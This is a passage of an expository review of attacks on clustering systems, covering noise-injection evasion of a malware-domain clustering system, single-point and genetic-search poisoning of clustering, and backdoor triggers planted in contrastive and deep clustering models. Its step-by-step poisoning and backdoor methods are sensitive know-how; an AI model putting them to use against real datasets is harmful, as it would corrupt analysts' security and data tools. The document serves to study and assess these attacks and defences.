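The choice is difficult because small real groups can look exactly like planted ones. García-Escudero and colleagues ran TCLUST on six measurements of each of 200 old Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit, asking for two groups and discarding 8 per cent, or 16 notes. One group contained most of the genuine notes and the other most of the forgeries. But the discarded notes included 15 forgeries with a clearly different pattern, which other researchers had already identified. The method had treated a second type of forgery as contamination, though an investigator would probably want to know about it.

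The same problem arises with the points at 16 and 17. If k = 2 and the operator discards two points, these are the two removed. If k = 3 and the operator discards nothing, they form a third group. Both results fit the data well, with objective values of 4 and 4.5, so the operator cannot tell from the fit which one is right.

Hennig (2023) wrote in *Some issues in robust clustering* that he knew of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. Operators can set a minimum cluster size, but an attacker who learns it can plant a group just large enough to pass. They can also set a minimum density, but an attacker can often easily place points close together. Hennig argues that no automatic method can make this distinction from the data alone. Software that seems to do so uses default settings in place of the user's decision.

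The trimming share is one such decision. Planted points get through if it is too low, and real groups disappear if it is too high. VirusTotal receives about a million new files a day, so discarding 5 per cent would remove about 50,000 files daily, possibly including the new families that analysts most want to find. Screening files before clustering could reduce the share a robust method has to discard, but the operator would still have to estimate how many planted files remained.

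### Proofs and tests

A worst-case proof is better evidence than a test if its conditions hold, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried. An attacker who knows the method will therefore try to break those conditions by planting more points than the trimming share allows or by forming a group tighter than a real one.

The experiments are less demanding than the proofs. Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues tested trimming on anomalies in simulated data, and García-Escudero and Gordaliza added two real datasets. Zheng and Li searched for the most damaging changes, but they attacked convex clustering on data with a single feature. The attacks on malware and app collections targeted single linkage and DBSCAN, so they don't show how many planted files it would take to defeat trimming in a real collection.

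## From 2017: attackers who cannot see the data or the algorithm

The attacks on Malheur assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, which hardly any real attacker has. Starting in 2017, researchers took away parts of this knowledge and measured what an attacker could still do.

### Clustering domain names by who looks them up

In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017), Chen, Monrose and colleagues attacked Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that detects malware from failed domain name lookups. Some malware contacts the criminals who control it by generating many domain names a day and trying them in turn. The criminals register only a few of the names, so most lookups fail. Machines with the same malware try many of the same non-existent names. Pleiades links each machine to the non-existent names it looked up, clusters names looked up by the same machines, and passes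 each cluster to a classifier. The classifier uses the characters in the names to estimate the probability that the cluster belongs to a particular malware family.

An attacker who alters a file can work out its new features from the file alone, but a name's place in this clustering depends on lookups by every machine on the network, which an attacker normally can't see. Chen and colleagues therefore defined three levels of knowledge. With minimal knowledge, the attacker has only public information and whatever the infected machines can observe. With moderate knowledge, the attacker also has surrogate data, in this case a day of traffic from a US university. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the defender's own data. At every level, the attacker knows the features, the algorithm and its settings, and can test names on a classifier like the real one.

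They wrote their own version of Pleiades and ran it on 12 days of traffic from a large telecommunications company, which averaged 262,000 machines and 1.8 million non-existent names a day. The university network had 8,782 machines, and only 227 of its 210,000 non-existent names also appeared in the company's data.

### Fake lookups with the same pattern

The first attack, targeted noise injection, adds lookups that copy the pattern of the real ones. Suppose infected machine A looks up the names x1 and x2, and infected machine B looks up x2 and x3. The attacker invents three harmless-looking names, y1, y2 and y3, and instructs A to also look up y1 and y2, and B to also look up y2 and y3. The same machines now look up each invented name and its counterpart, so a method that relies on who looked up what cannot tell them apart. The invented names join the malware's cluster, and the classifier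 no longer recognises the mixture.

Chen and colleagues tried this against three clustering methods. Spectral clustering compresses the graph into a few dimensions before grouping the names. Community discovery looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. Node2vec takes random walks through the graph and places names close together if they often appear near each other on those walks. The table gives the percentage of malware clusters that the classifier labelled correctly. The attacker had minimal knowledge and added one invented name for each real one.

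| Clustering method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 99.6 | 0 |
| Community discovery | 80 | 2 |
| node2vec | 89 | 0.8 |

More knowledge did not help the attacker. Under spectral clustering, the median probability that the classifier gave to the correct family fell to 0 per cent when the attacker had minimal knowledge and to 10 per cent when the attacker had the defender's data. The same fake lookups worked against all three methods, so the attack did not depend on the simulated attacker's knowledge of which one Pleiades used.

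Extra lookups could make infected machines easier to notice. But about 91 per cent of them already looked up more non-existent names than 95 per cent of all machines, so the attack barely changed their rank. The other 9 per cent rose on average from the 70th percentile to the 89th.

The malware's real names still end up together, in clusters where at least half of the names are noise. An analyst reading such a cluster might recognise the real names, but Chen and colleagues measured only the classifier's response.

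### Groups too small to notice

The second attack reduces the malware's own lookups by using fewer names or having fewer machines look up each name. This can work because spectral clustering loses detail when it compresses the graph and tends to put small groups into one huge mixed cluster.

Chen and colleagues tested this on ten infected machines that looked up 618 names. The attacker could keep any number of the names and have one to ten machines look up each one, which gives 6,180 combinations. About 75 per cent of these hid the malware from spectral clustering, and 71 per cent hid it from node2vec. An attacker with minimal knowledge could pick a combination at random and would probably succeed, but could not check whether the attack had worked.

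An attacker who had the defender's data could find the least disruptive combination that worked. Against spectral clustering, it was enough to cut the names from 618 to 380 and have all ten machines look up every one. This would leave the criminals with fewer names but raise the number of links between names and machines from 48 to 61 per cent of the maximum possible with the original 618 names.

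Community discovery resisted this attack much better because it keeps even tiny groups separate. To evade it, an attacker would have to give each infected machine its own set of names. Chen and colleagues considered this too demanding to be worth testing.

The attack became easier as the network grew. With only a tenth of the machines, most combinations failed, and more succeeded as machines were added. Kloft and Laskov found the opposite effect for a drifting mean, where more legitimate traffic made the attack harder. Because the attack here gets easier with size, a surrogate smaller than the real network gives the attacker a cautious estimate of what will work. All the combinations that worked on the university data also worked on the company's.

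Better settings made the attack harder. Chen and colleagues had set spectral clustering to 35 dimensions by a standard rule. With 200 dimensions, even an attacker with perfect knowledge had to cut the names to about 60, losing 79 per cent of the original lookups. The researchers reported that such changes could reduce the attack's success rate from 75 to 25 per cent.

To defend against fake lookups, they retrained the classifier on noisy clusters. It then mislabelled an average of only 7.3 per cent of clusters, even when the attacker added twice as much noise as the training clusters contained. However, false alarms for one malware family rose from 0.32 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, and the defence works only against kinds of noise the defender has already seen. Retraining also leaves the clusters as mixed as before and relies on labelled examples to interpret them.

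### One altered point that moves others

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Anshuman Chhabra, Abhishek Roy and Prasant Mohapatra considered an attacker who doesn't know the clustering algorithm and can alter only one existing point. The attacker tries to make other, unaltered points switch clusters. They called these "spill-over" points.

For example, k-means with k = 2 divides the points 0, 1, 2, 3.8, 3.9, 6, 7 and 8 into {0, 1, 2, 3.8, 3.9} and {6, 7, 8}, with a sum of squared distances of 13.75. An attacker changes 3.9 to 4.5. Leaving both middle points in the left-hand group would now give a sum of 16.15, and moving only the altered point to the right-hand group would give 14.57. Moving both gives 13.99, the lowest of the three, so the untouched point at 3.8 switches groups too.

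The attack works on two clusters at a time and assumes that a line or hyperplane can separate them. The attacker picks the point in one cluster nearest to the centre of the other, then searches for the change to that point that alters the most pairs, re-running the clustering for each candidate change. The attacker therefore needs the full dataset, a way to get it clustered, and at least an approximate version of the distance measure.

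Chhabra and colleagues proved that spill-over points can exist under k-means. In the proof, the attacker moves a point x from a cluster of n points with centre c to the centre of the other cluster. The other centre stays where it was, but the first one moves away from x by

(x − c)/(n − 1)

The border between the clusters shifts in the same direction, and any point it passes switches clusters. By the same formula, the centre of a cluster of a million points moves by only a millionth of its distance from x, which limits the attack. A large cluster may have more points near the border, so some may still switch, but they would be a tiny share of the whole.

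Their second theorem, about attackers who have only an approximate distance measure, is weaker. A point switches only if its distance to the new centre minus its distance to the old one is negative. The proof shows only that this difference is greater than some negative number, so it could still be positive and the point would then not switch.

They also tried to keep the altered point from looking like an outlier. They scored how central each point was to the clusters, feature by feature, and required the altered point to score higher than the lowest tenth of the dataset. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) found that this check missed altered digit images with pixels brighter than the image format allows. An operator could detect these by checking the range of the pixel values. When Cinà and colleagues forced the pixels back into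 range, the number of points that switched fell from 11 to 9 in one test and from 24 to 21 in another.

### A search that needs only the clusters

Cinà and colleagues designed an attack that can alter many points at once and does not require the clusters to be separable by a straight line. The attacker can read the dataset, submit altered versions of it to the clustering system and see the resulting groups, but knows nothing about the algorithm or its settings.

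The attacker first chooses a victim cluster and a target cluster, and selects the members of the victim cluster nearest to the target's centre. A candidate attack is a table of changes to those points. It receives the score

AMI(clean groups, poisoned groups) + λ × (number of values changed) × (largest change)

and the attacker wants this to be as low as possible. The first term falls as the poisoned groups become less like the clean ones, and the second penalises changes that are widespread or large. With n points and d features, Cinà and colleagues set λ to 1/(255nd) in their main tests. On clothing images, where no change could exceed 1, the penalty was therefore at most 0.004. It mainly helped to choose between candidates that did similar damage.

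The search borrows from evolution, which is why programmers call it a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with one random table of changes, submit the altered data and score the result.
2. Pick an earlier table at random, favouring low scores. A table that scores 0.2 is 2.2 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 1.
3. Usually, swap some entries of the latest table with the corresponding entries of the one picked.
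4. Change a few entries at random, and reset a smaller number to zero.
5. Submit the newly altered data, score the result and return to step 2.

After 110 queries, the attacker uses the best table found. To find a good one this quickly, Cinà and colleagues allowed only changes that pointed from the victim cluster's centre towards the target's. They proved that the search would eventually find the best possible table within its limits, but the proof does not establish how good the result is after 110 queries.

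They tested the attack on 800 pictures of ankle boots and 800 of shirts, on 1,600 photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, and on 1,400 newsgroup posts about baseball or guns. They attacked k-means, spectral clustering and Ward's method, a hierarchical algorithm that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres. For the posts, they used versions of k-means and spectral clustering that ran several times and kept the grouping with the best silhouette score. All the algorithms became less accurate as the changes to the data grew. On the images, k-means held up better than spectral clustering.

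The strongest of these attacks needed control over a large share of the data. On the clothing images, the attacker altered between 1 and 60 per cent of the boots, which is at most 480 images, or 30 per cent of the whole dataset.

In a separate comparison, the attacker could alter only one point, as in the work of Chhabra and colleagues. The table shows how many points switched clusters, including the altered point, and how many of that point's values the attacker changed. The results for Cinà and colleagues are averages over 20 runs with the same limit on the size of each change.

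| Data | Points | Algorithm | Chhabra: switched / values changed | Cinà: switched / values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large digit images, 3 and 2 | 400 | Ward | 2 / 413 | 12 / 30 |
| Large digit images, 4 and 1 | 400 | Ward | 11 / 152 | 12 / 75 |
| Small digit images, 9 and 8 | 354 | Ward | 21 / 54 | 21 / 7 |
| Small digit images, 4 and 1 | 363 | Ward | 24 / 14 | 24 / 7 |
| Wheat seeds | 140 | k-means | 2 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
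| Hand postures | 400 | k-means | 5 / 9 | 5 / 1 |

The genetic search moved at least as many points with fewer changes. Both attacks had more effect on Ward's method than on k-means in most of these tests, probably because a small change can make Ward's method attach a whole branch of points to a different cluster. With the wheat seeds, only one untouched point switched clusters.

Cinà and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not have the target data. They drew two separate samples of boots and shirts, prepared the altered images using one, and found that these images still damaged the clustering of the other. Images altered to disrupt k-means also fooled several classifiers trained on clean, labelled pictures. The search had moved the boots towards the average shirt, which helps explain this result.

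### Updating a stand-in instead of starting again

Each query in the genetic search clusters the entire dataset again, although most points have not changed. In January 2026, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues published *Sonic*, a version that avoids most of this repetition. It uses a surrogate algorithm, FISHDBC, which can add points to an existing clustering. The attacker clusters the unaltered points once, saves the result, and for each candidate attack adds only the altered points to a copy.

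FISHDBC approximates HDBSCAN*, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts its radius to the density of each region. Sonic damaged HDBSCAN* about as much as the slower search did by attacking it directly. On 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, Sonic was about 27 times faster with 1 per cent of the points altered, and eight to ten times faster with 10 per cent. On features that a neural network had extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs, it was about 84 times faster at 1 per cent and 22 times at 10 per cent. The speed advantage disappeared for datasets with fewer than about 500 points or 200 features.

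Villani and colleagues call Sonic a black-box attack because the search uses only the resulting groups. But unlike Cinà and colleagues, they assume the attacker knows the target algorithm, and they use that knowledge to speed up the attack. Sonic also needs a surrogate that can be updated, and not every clustering method has one.

They tried the same altered points on six targets to see what happens when the attacker prepares for the wrong algorithm. The table gives the AMI after the attack, where 1 means the groups did not change. The percentages are the shares of altered points. In each pair of columns, the second attack could also make larger changes to each value. DBSCAN* is a version of DBSCAN that treats points on the edge of a cluster as noise.

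| Target algorithm | Digits, 1% | Digits, 10% | Newsgroup posts, 5% | Newsgroup posts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The published article labels both sets of results as newsgroup posts, but the first set is for digits, as Villani and colleagues stated in a 2024 preprint.

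The attack also worked against methods that link nearby points, but at low strength it had almost no effect on the digits under average linkage, complete linkage or Ward's method. The low scores for DBSCAN* and single linkage are hard to interpret because they stayed the same when the attack became stronger. Either the weaker attack had already done all the damage it could, or these methods were unreliable on this data even without an attack. Villani and colleagues give clean-data scores only for HDBSCAN* and FISHDBC, so readers can't tell which.

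The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. With 10 per cent of the newsgroup posts altered, an attack prepared on a surrogate that imitated HDBSCAN* reduced that algorithm's AMI to 0.49. When the surrogate imitated DBSCAN* or single linkage, HDBSCAN*'s AMI stayed at 0.96. Mohus and Li also concluded from their review that an attack's success depends greatly on what the attacker knows about the target.

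Most of the tests also used simpler data than a real collection would contain. Except for the newsgroup posts, which covered four topics, each dataset contained two classes that Villani and colleagues chose because the algorithms separated them well. They then kept the 2,000 examples closest to the centre of each class.

The article also contradicts itself about what an attacker should do. It says that for the digits and clothing images, the size of the changes matters more than the number of altered points, but the next sentence says that the attacker does better by altering more points, even if the changes are less visible. The 2024 preprint names the number of points as the more important factor, which fits the second sentence, so the published version probably contains a mistake.

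### How much of the objection remains

Chen and colleagues provide the best answer to the original objection. Their fake lookups worked against three clustering methods on traffic from a real network, without access to the defender's data. The attacker still had to know that the system grouped names by the machines that looked them up, and had to invent names that the classifier would label harmless. But lookups suit the attacker unusually well, because a pattern of lookups can be copied exactly without knowing where it will lie among everyone else's traffic. An attacker who wants to merge the clusters of two particular malware families still needs to know roughly where those clusters are.

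Most of the other attacks need access to the data instead of knowledge of the algorithm. Chhabra and colleagues and Villani and colleagues give the attacker the complete dataset, as do Cinà and colleagues in all but one of their clustering tests. In that test, the surrogate data came from the same image collection as the target data, so the two were much more alike than the university's traffic and the company's. Attacks on neural networks that learn to cluster have since used surrogates too. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), a black-box attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data.

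The 110 queries are also hard to make, because each requires a complete clustering of the data with the attacker's latest changes. If an operator re-clusters once a day, the search would take almost four months, and on a service like VirusTotal the rest of the data would keep changing in the meantime. An operator can also keep the clusters private. An attacker with a good surrogate dataset can run the queries on that instead, but must then guess the algorithm, and Sonic's results suggest that a wrong guess can ruin the attack.

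Chhabra, Cinà, Villani and their colleagues also alter existing points, which an uploader to a shared collection usually cannot do. Adding points may be enough to have a similar effect. In the example with 3.8 and 3.9, adding a point at 4.5 moves both to the right-hand group without altering either. But none of the three papers tests how well its attack works when the attacker can only add points. The attacks also mostly change feature values, and an attacker would still have to turn those changes into real files or messages.

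The largest remaining gap is dataset size. Chhabra and colleagues used at most 400 points, Cinà and colleagues used about 1,600, and Villani and colleagues' timing tests on artificial data stopped at 5,000. A speed-up of 84 times makes larger tests feasible, but nobody has shown that a search of this kind can find a damaging change in a collection of millions. Only Chen and colleagues worked at that scale, and they found that the small-community attack became easier as the network grew.

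## From 2021: poisoning the learned features on which clusters are built

Every attack so far adds or moves points while the distance measure stays fixed. A fixed measure works poorly for photographs because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Software therefore often passes each image through a neural network and clusters the resulting embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for similar images. Deep clustering trains the network to produce embeddings and cluster assignments jointly. According to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, such methods have substantially outperformed k-means and spectral clustering, especially on complex images.

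The network learns which pictures are similar by training on a large unlabelled collection, often gathered from the web. An attacker who poisons that collection can change the distances the network computes between pictures the attacker has never seen.

Suppose poisoning has taught a network to respond to a small coloured square. The square is called a trigger, and the learned response is called a backdoor. The network represents six pictures by the numbers 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and adding the square to a picture changes its number to a fifth of the original plus four-fifths of 7. With the square added to all six, the numbers become 5.6, 5.8, 6, 6.8, 7 and 7.2. Single linkage with a cut of 1.2 then puts the pictures in one group, and k-means with centres at 1 and 7 assigns them all to the cluster centred at 7. Without the square, the backdoor stays dormant, so the pictures keep their original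 numbers and the two groups look normal.

### A chain that carries a label

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an early attack of this kind, which used a chain of unlabelled images against classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. During training, such a classifier predicts labels for the unlabelled images and then learns from its confident predictions. One method uses a prediction once the model's confidence in it reaches 95 per cent. Labels therefore spread from the labelled examples to similar images, and from those to others.

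Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a frog as a truck. The attacker picks a truck picture x′ that already has a label, blends it with the frog picture x*, and adds the blends to the unlabelled data:

x(α) = (1 − α)·x′ + α·x*

Here α rises from 0 to 1 in small steps. The first image is the truck, which the model soon classifies correctly. Each later image is almost identical to the one before it, so the model gives it the same label, until it also labels the frog a truck. In one training run that Carlini recorded, the model recognised the first image after ten passes through the data and gave the last one the wrong label after about 80.

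Carlini compared the chain to the bridge points of Biggio and colleagues. Both fill a gap with small steps and fail if a step is too wide. When too few blends lay near the target, the label spread about nine-tenths of the way to the target and stopped. A bridge merges two clusters, but the chain changes the label of only one image. The model's overall accuracy stays intact, so testing it on held-out examples, the usual safeguard for a classifier, would not reveal the attack.

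A chain also needs a labelled picture at one end. When Carlini started from an unlabelled picture of a truck, both ends usually got the same label, but it was often neither "truck" nor "frog". A blend in the middle had passed the confidence threshold with a third label, which then spread in both directions. Adding more chains around the starting picture helped. With these chains and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, about half of the attempts produced the chosen label, and all of them made the model misclassify the target.

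The attack needed far less poisoned data when it started from a labelled picture. Chains making up 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data, about 50 images in a collection of 50,000, worked in 67 per cent of attempts across three datasets and three learning methods. Chains making up 0.5 per cent worked in 91 per cent of attempts. The more accurate methods were easier to attack, which Carlini attributed to their learning more from the unlabelled data. Each combination had only eight attempts, because training one model could take days.

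### Why a small square becomes a shared feature

Contrastive learning uses no labels at all. For each image, the software makes two altered views by cropping it at random, flipping it or changing its colours. Training pulls the embeddings of the two views together and, in many versions, pushes them away from those of other images. For one view, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −ln( e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)) )

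where s is the similarity of the two views, sⱼ is the similarity to another image j, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly differences count. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With τ = 0.5 and one other image at similarity 0.1, the loss is 0.37 when s = 0.5 and 0.18 when s = 0.9.

The network can reduce the loss by recognising anything that survives the alterations. Ideally this is what the picture shows, so that it matches a dog's head with the same dog's legs. But a square of fixed colours survives flipping and many crops, and it looks almost the same in every picture, so it is easier to match than a dog. A network trained on enough pictures containing the square learns to detect it, and then represents those pictures as similar whatever else they show.

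Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this on a collection of photographs in 100 categories. They pasted a square onto half of the images in one category, about 650 pictures or 0.5 per cent of the collection. After training networks without labels, they fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings and ran it on 5,000 test images with the square added.

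Unpoisoned networks misclassified about 13 to 23 of these images as the chosen category. Three poisoned networks that pull views together averaged 461, 830 and 1,442. The results varied widely by category. In the most vulnerable network, they ranged from 289 images for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks.

The attack barely affected two older methods, which learn by solving jigsaw puzzles or detecting rotation instead of comparing views, although these methods were much less accurate. When Saha and colleagues let the square appear in only one of the two views, the average fell from 461 to 52. This supports the explanation that the square must appear in both views for the attack to work.

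The square also has to be placed on a particular kind of image. When Saha and colleagues added it to a random 5 per cent of the collection, ten times as many images as before, accuracy on images with the square was 41.7 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for an unpoisoned network.

### Images with captions

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that learn to match images with their captions. They pasted a square onto 300 of 3 million images and gave those images captions about one kind of object. The attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Planting just three image-caption pairs made the model misclassify one particular image in a chosen way in 40 per cent of trials. Captions provide some of the information that labels would, so this setting is easier for an attacker than one with images alone.

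With 300 planted pairs, the attack worked about equally well in collections of 50,000 and 3 million. The number of planted pairs therefore appeared to matter more than their share of the data, as it later did in some tests on language models.

Carlini and Terzis's most relevant measurement for clustering is the similarity between image embeddings. Two random images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, but with the square on both it was 0.78. For embeddings of length 1 with similarity s, distance = √(2 − 2s), so the typical distance between two images fell from 1.34 to 0.66. They did not cluster the embeddings, but any method that did would have to use those distances.

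### Suppressing everything except the trigger

These attacks are limited because a panda with a square on it still has the features of a panda. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, found a way to suppress those features. They planted images with two halves, one showing the target category, such as a dog, and the other showing an unrelated picture with the square. Random cropping sometimes takes one view from each half, and training then pulls the features of the unrelated picture towards those of the dog. The unrelated halves have little in common except the square, so the network learns to ignore the rest of a picture when the square is present.

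The mathematics shows why this helps. The embedding of a picture with the square has a part of size a that points towards the target category and a part of size b at right angles to it. Its similarity to the target is

a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving b raises it to 0.83 even though a has not changed. A smaller b also makes it harder for clustering to separate pandas with the square from lorries with the square.

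Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned 0.5 per cent of the same 100-category collection. The network then put between 65 and 97 per cent of test images with the square in the target category, depending on which of four contrastive methods had trained it. The attack relies on random cropping. Without it, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3 to 0.9 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 66.1 to 36.1 per cent.

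Other attacks have proved less reliable. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) re-tested six of them in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Two did no better than chance with any of four contrastive methods, because they rely on the target category being missing from the training data. Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded 13 to 39 per cent of the time. Another, CTRL, succeeded 98 per cent of the time with one method and failed completely with another. Only Noisy Alignment and BLTO, which optimises its trigger on a surrogate, worked well with all four.

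BLTO's score is partly misleading. Chen, Gui and colleagues had found that its trigger resembles the target category so closely that it succeeds 80 to 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 even with unpoisoned networks. The failures also need careful interpretation. On the 100-category collection, the attack by Saha and colleagues did hardly better than chance in the re-test but succeeded 34 to 70 per cent of the time in the 2025 experiments. The size of the square probably explains the difference. Dai and colleagues kept it fixed when they moved from images 32 pixels wide to images 224 pixels wide, so it covered only a tiny part of the larger images.

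Dai and colleagues also measured how much adding a trigger raises the average similarity between images from many classes. Noisy Alignment raised it by between 0.14 and 0.60. On CIFAR-10, the simpler square raised it by 0.05 to 0.16, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 in networks trained on other, clean data. A trigger can therefore make unrelated images more similar even when it rarely sends them to the category the attacker chose.

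### A backdoor in the clusters themselves

These researchers all judged the embeddings by a classifier or a similarity score. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zifeng Zhou and colleagues measured the damage to the clusters directly. They believe theirs is the first systematic study of backdoors in deep contrastive clustering.

Their main target, Contrastive Clustering, gives each image an embedding and a probability of belonging to each cluster. It trains the embeddings on two views of each image, as described above. For each cluster, it also lists the probabilities that the images in a batch belong to that cluster, with one list for each set of views. Training pulls the two lists for the same cluster together and pushes different clusters' lists apart. A further term keeps all the images from ending up in one cluster.

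Both comparisons may strengthen a trigger's effect. The trigger makes the embeddings of poisoned images similar, so their cluster probabilities become similar too, and the second comparison then reinforces those probabilities. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation for their results, but their experiments do not separate the contributions of the two levels.

They used ImageNet-10 and STL-10, each with 13,000 images in ten classes, and ImageNet-Dogs, with 19,500 images of 15 breeds. In the main experiment, they gave each class its own coloured square and pasted it onto some of the training images in that class. At test time, they added squares that belonged to other classes.

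Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean inputs (per cent), accuracy on triggered inputs (per cent) and NMI on triggered inputs.

| Poisoned share | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 89.0 / 0.86 | 36.6 / 36.5 / 0.42 | 74.8 / 74.5 / 0.67 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 / 0.79 | 40.5 / 16.7 / 0.10 | 78.7 / 9.3 / 0.35 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 / 0.56 | 25.1 / 10.1 / 0.06 | 76.5 / 10.4 / 0.44 |
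| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 / 0.41 | 37.2 / 9.6 / 0.02 | 75.1 / 9.6 / 0.32 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 / 0.37 | 35.1 / 7.2 / 0.01 | 74.5 / 8.4 / 0.14 |

On ImageNet-10 and STL-10, a poisoned model was about as accurate on clean images as an unpoisoned one, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack. The results on the dog dataset are less clear. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 25.1 to 40.5 per cent with no obvious pattern, so chance may account for some of the differences between rows.

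The first row shows that the squares do almost no harm to an unpoisoned model. This distinguishes the backdoor from an attack on trained deep clustering models that Anshuman Chhabra and colleagues published in 2022. Their attacker leaves the training data alone and searches for changes to an input that will make the model put it in the wrong cluster. Clean training data would therefore prevent the backdoor but not their attack. A poisoner, by contrast, can choose almost any durable pattern in advance, because the model learns to respond to it during training.

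### Accuracy below the possible minimum

Three of the four STL-10 scores for poisoned models on triggered inputs are below 10 per cent, which is impossible under the usual definition of clustering accuracy. That definition pairs clusters with classes so as to match as many images as possible. Ten clusters and ten classes can be paired in order, then shifted by one place, then by two, and so on. Together, these ten pairings count every image exactly once, so at least one of them must match a tenth of the images or more.

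Zhou and colleagues refer to the standard protocol without giving a formula. They most likely paired clusters with classes on the clean images and kept the same pairs for the triggered ones. The reported NMI of 0.44 supports this, because NMI does not depend on how clusters are paired with classes. If the best possible pairing matched only 10.4 per cent of the images, the clusters would contain almost no information about the classes and NMI would be close to 0.

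Keeping the pairs fixed is a reasonable way to score a backdoor, because an analyst who has named a cluster "cats" will apply that name to whatever arrives there later. But accuracy scored this way can fall even when the groups stay intact. If a trigger sent every cat to the dog cluster and every dog to the cat cluster, accuracy would be 0. Some of the damage on STL-10 is probably of this kind, with images of one class moving together to the wrong cluster. On ImageNet-Dogs, NMI fell to 0.06 or less at shares of 10 per cent and above, so the groups, which were poor to begin with, did break up.

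### Merging unlike images and splitting like ones

Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of damage. A trigger can merge unlike images, as the square did when it moved all six pictures close to 7. Splitting a group of similar images takes at least two triggers. For example, a second square could pull pictures towards 1 with the same strength. Adding it to the pictures at 6 and 7 moves them to 2 and 2.2, while adding the first square to the picture at 8 moves it to 7.2, so three pictures that belonged together end up in two clusters.

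Accuracy, NMI and the adjusted Rand index all fall whether a class merges with another or splits, so the published scores do not show how much each effect contributed. Zhou and colleagues did not report separate counts, such as the Split and Merge measures from 2013.

One experiment comes close to isolating merging. Zhou and colleagues poisoned a single class of ImageNet-10 with one square, then added that square to images from the other nine classes. Accuracy fell from 89.3 per cent on clean inputs to 80.5 per cent. If the square had drawn everything into one cluster, accuracy would have been about 10 per cent, so most images stayed where they were. With three different squares, accuracy ranged from 73.2 to 83.1 per cent. The attacker in that comparison poisoned 10 per cent of the collection, all in one class, which amounts to every image in that class because each class makes up a tenth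 of ImageNet-10.

### What the attacker needs

The poisoned shares are large. The smallest, 5 per cent, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-10 by only about two points. Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned images in a collection of 3 million, of which 5 per cent would be 150,000. Saha and colleagues and Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned 0.5 per cent, but they attacked embeddings and measured the effect with a classifier. It is still unknown whether so small a share could disrupt a deep clustering model.

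The attacker also needs to know the classes. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker without labels, but they used class identities to decide which square each training image received. They say they did this only to define the poisoned subsets and study the attack's scope. Matching squares to classes may matter more than that, because the square that Saha and colleagues scattered at random did little harm. People who upload their own photographs know what they show, so an attacker could match squares to classes without anyone else's labels, but would still have to guess which categories the model will form.

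The attack worked on four clustering architectures, but to very different degrees. Unpoisoned versions of all four were about 90 per cent accurate. With 10 per cent of ImageNet-10 poisoned, accuracy on triggered inputs was 73.3 per cent for Contrastive Clustering, 70.9 for PCLC, 65.6 for SACC and 28.8 for VTCC. PCLC uses features from several stages of the network, SACC alters its views more strongly, and VTCC uses a transformer, a different type of network. Zhou and colleagues do not give the poisoned models' accuracy on clean images for these three, so it isn't clear that the backdoor stayed hidden in them.

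The trigger's design also mattered. The most effective trigger was a square 50 pixels wide, which a person looking at the images could see. Squares of 40 or 60 pixels did less damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cropping weakens a smaller square and that a larger one interferes with the picture itself. Four other kinds of trigger, including faint waves and slight warping, lowered accuracy by only 2.7 to 5.5 points.

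### Repairing a poisoned model

Zhou and colleagues used distillation to repair a poisoned model, training it to imitate a model that had been trained without poisoned images. The training took 50 passes over a clean tenth of the data. On triggered ImageNet-10 images, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 85.8 per cent, close to the 89.0 per cent of an unpoisoned model, and NMI rose from 0.56 to 0.79.

This is a good recovery, but an operator who already has a clean teacher could use that teacher instead. Someone also has to screen a tenth of the images by hand, which means 1,300 here and 300,000 in a collection of 3 million. Zhou and colleagues tested the repair only on ImageNet-10, where the attack had done the least damage, and did not report how well the repaired model handled clean images.

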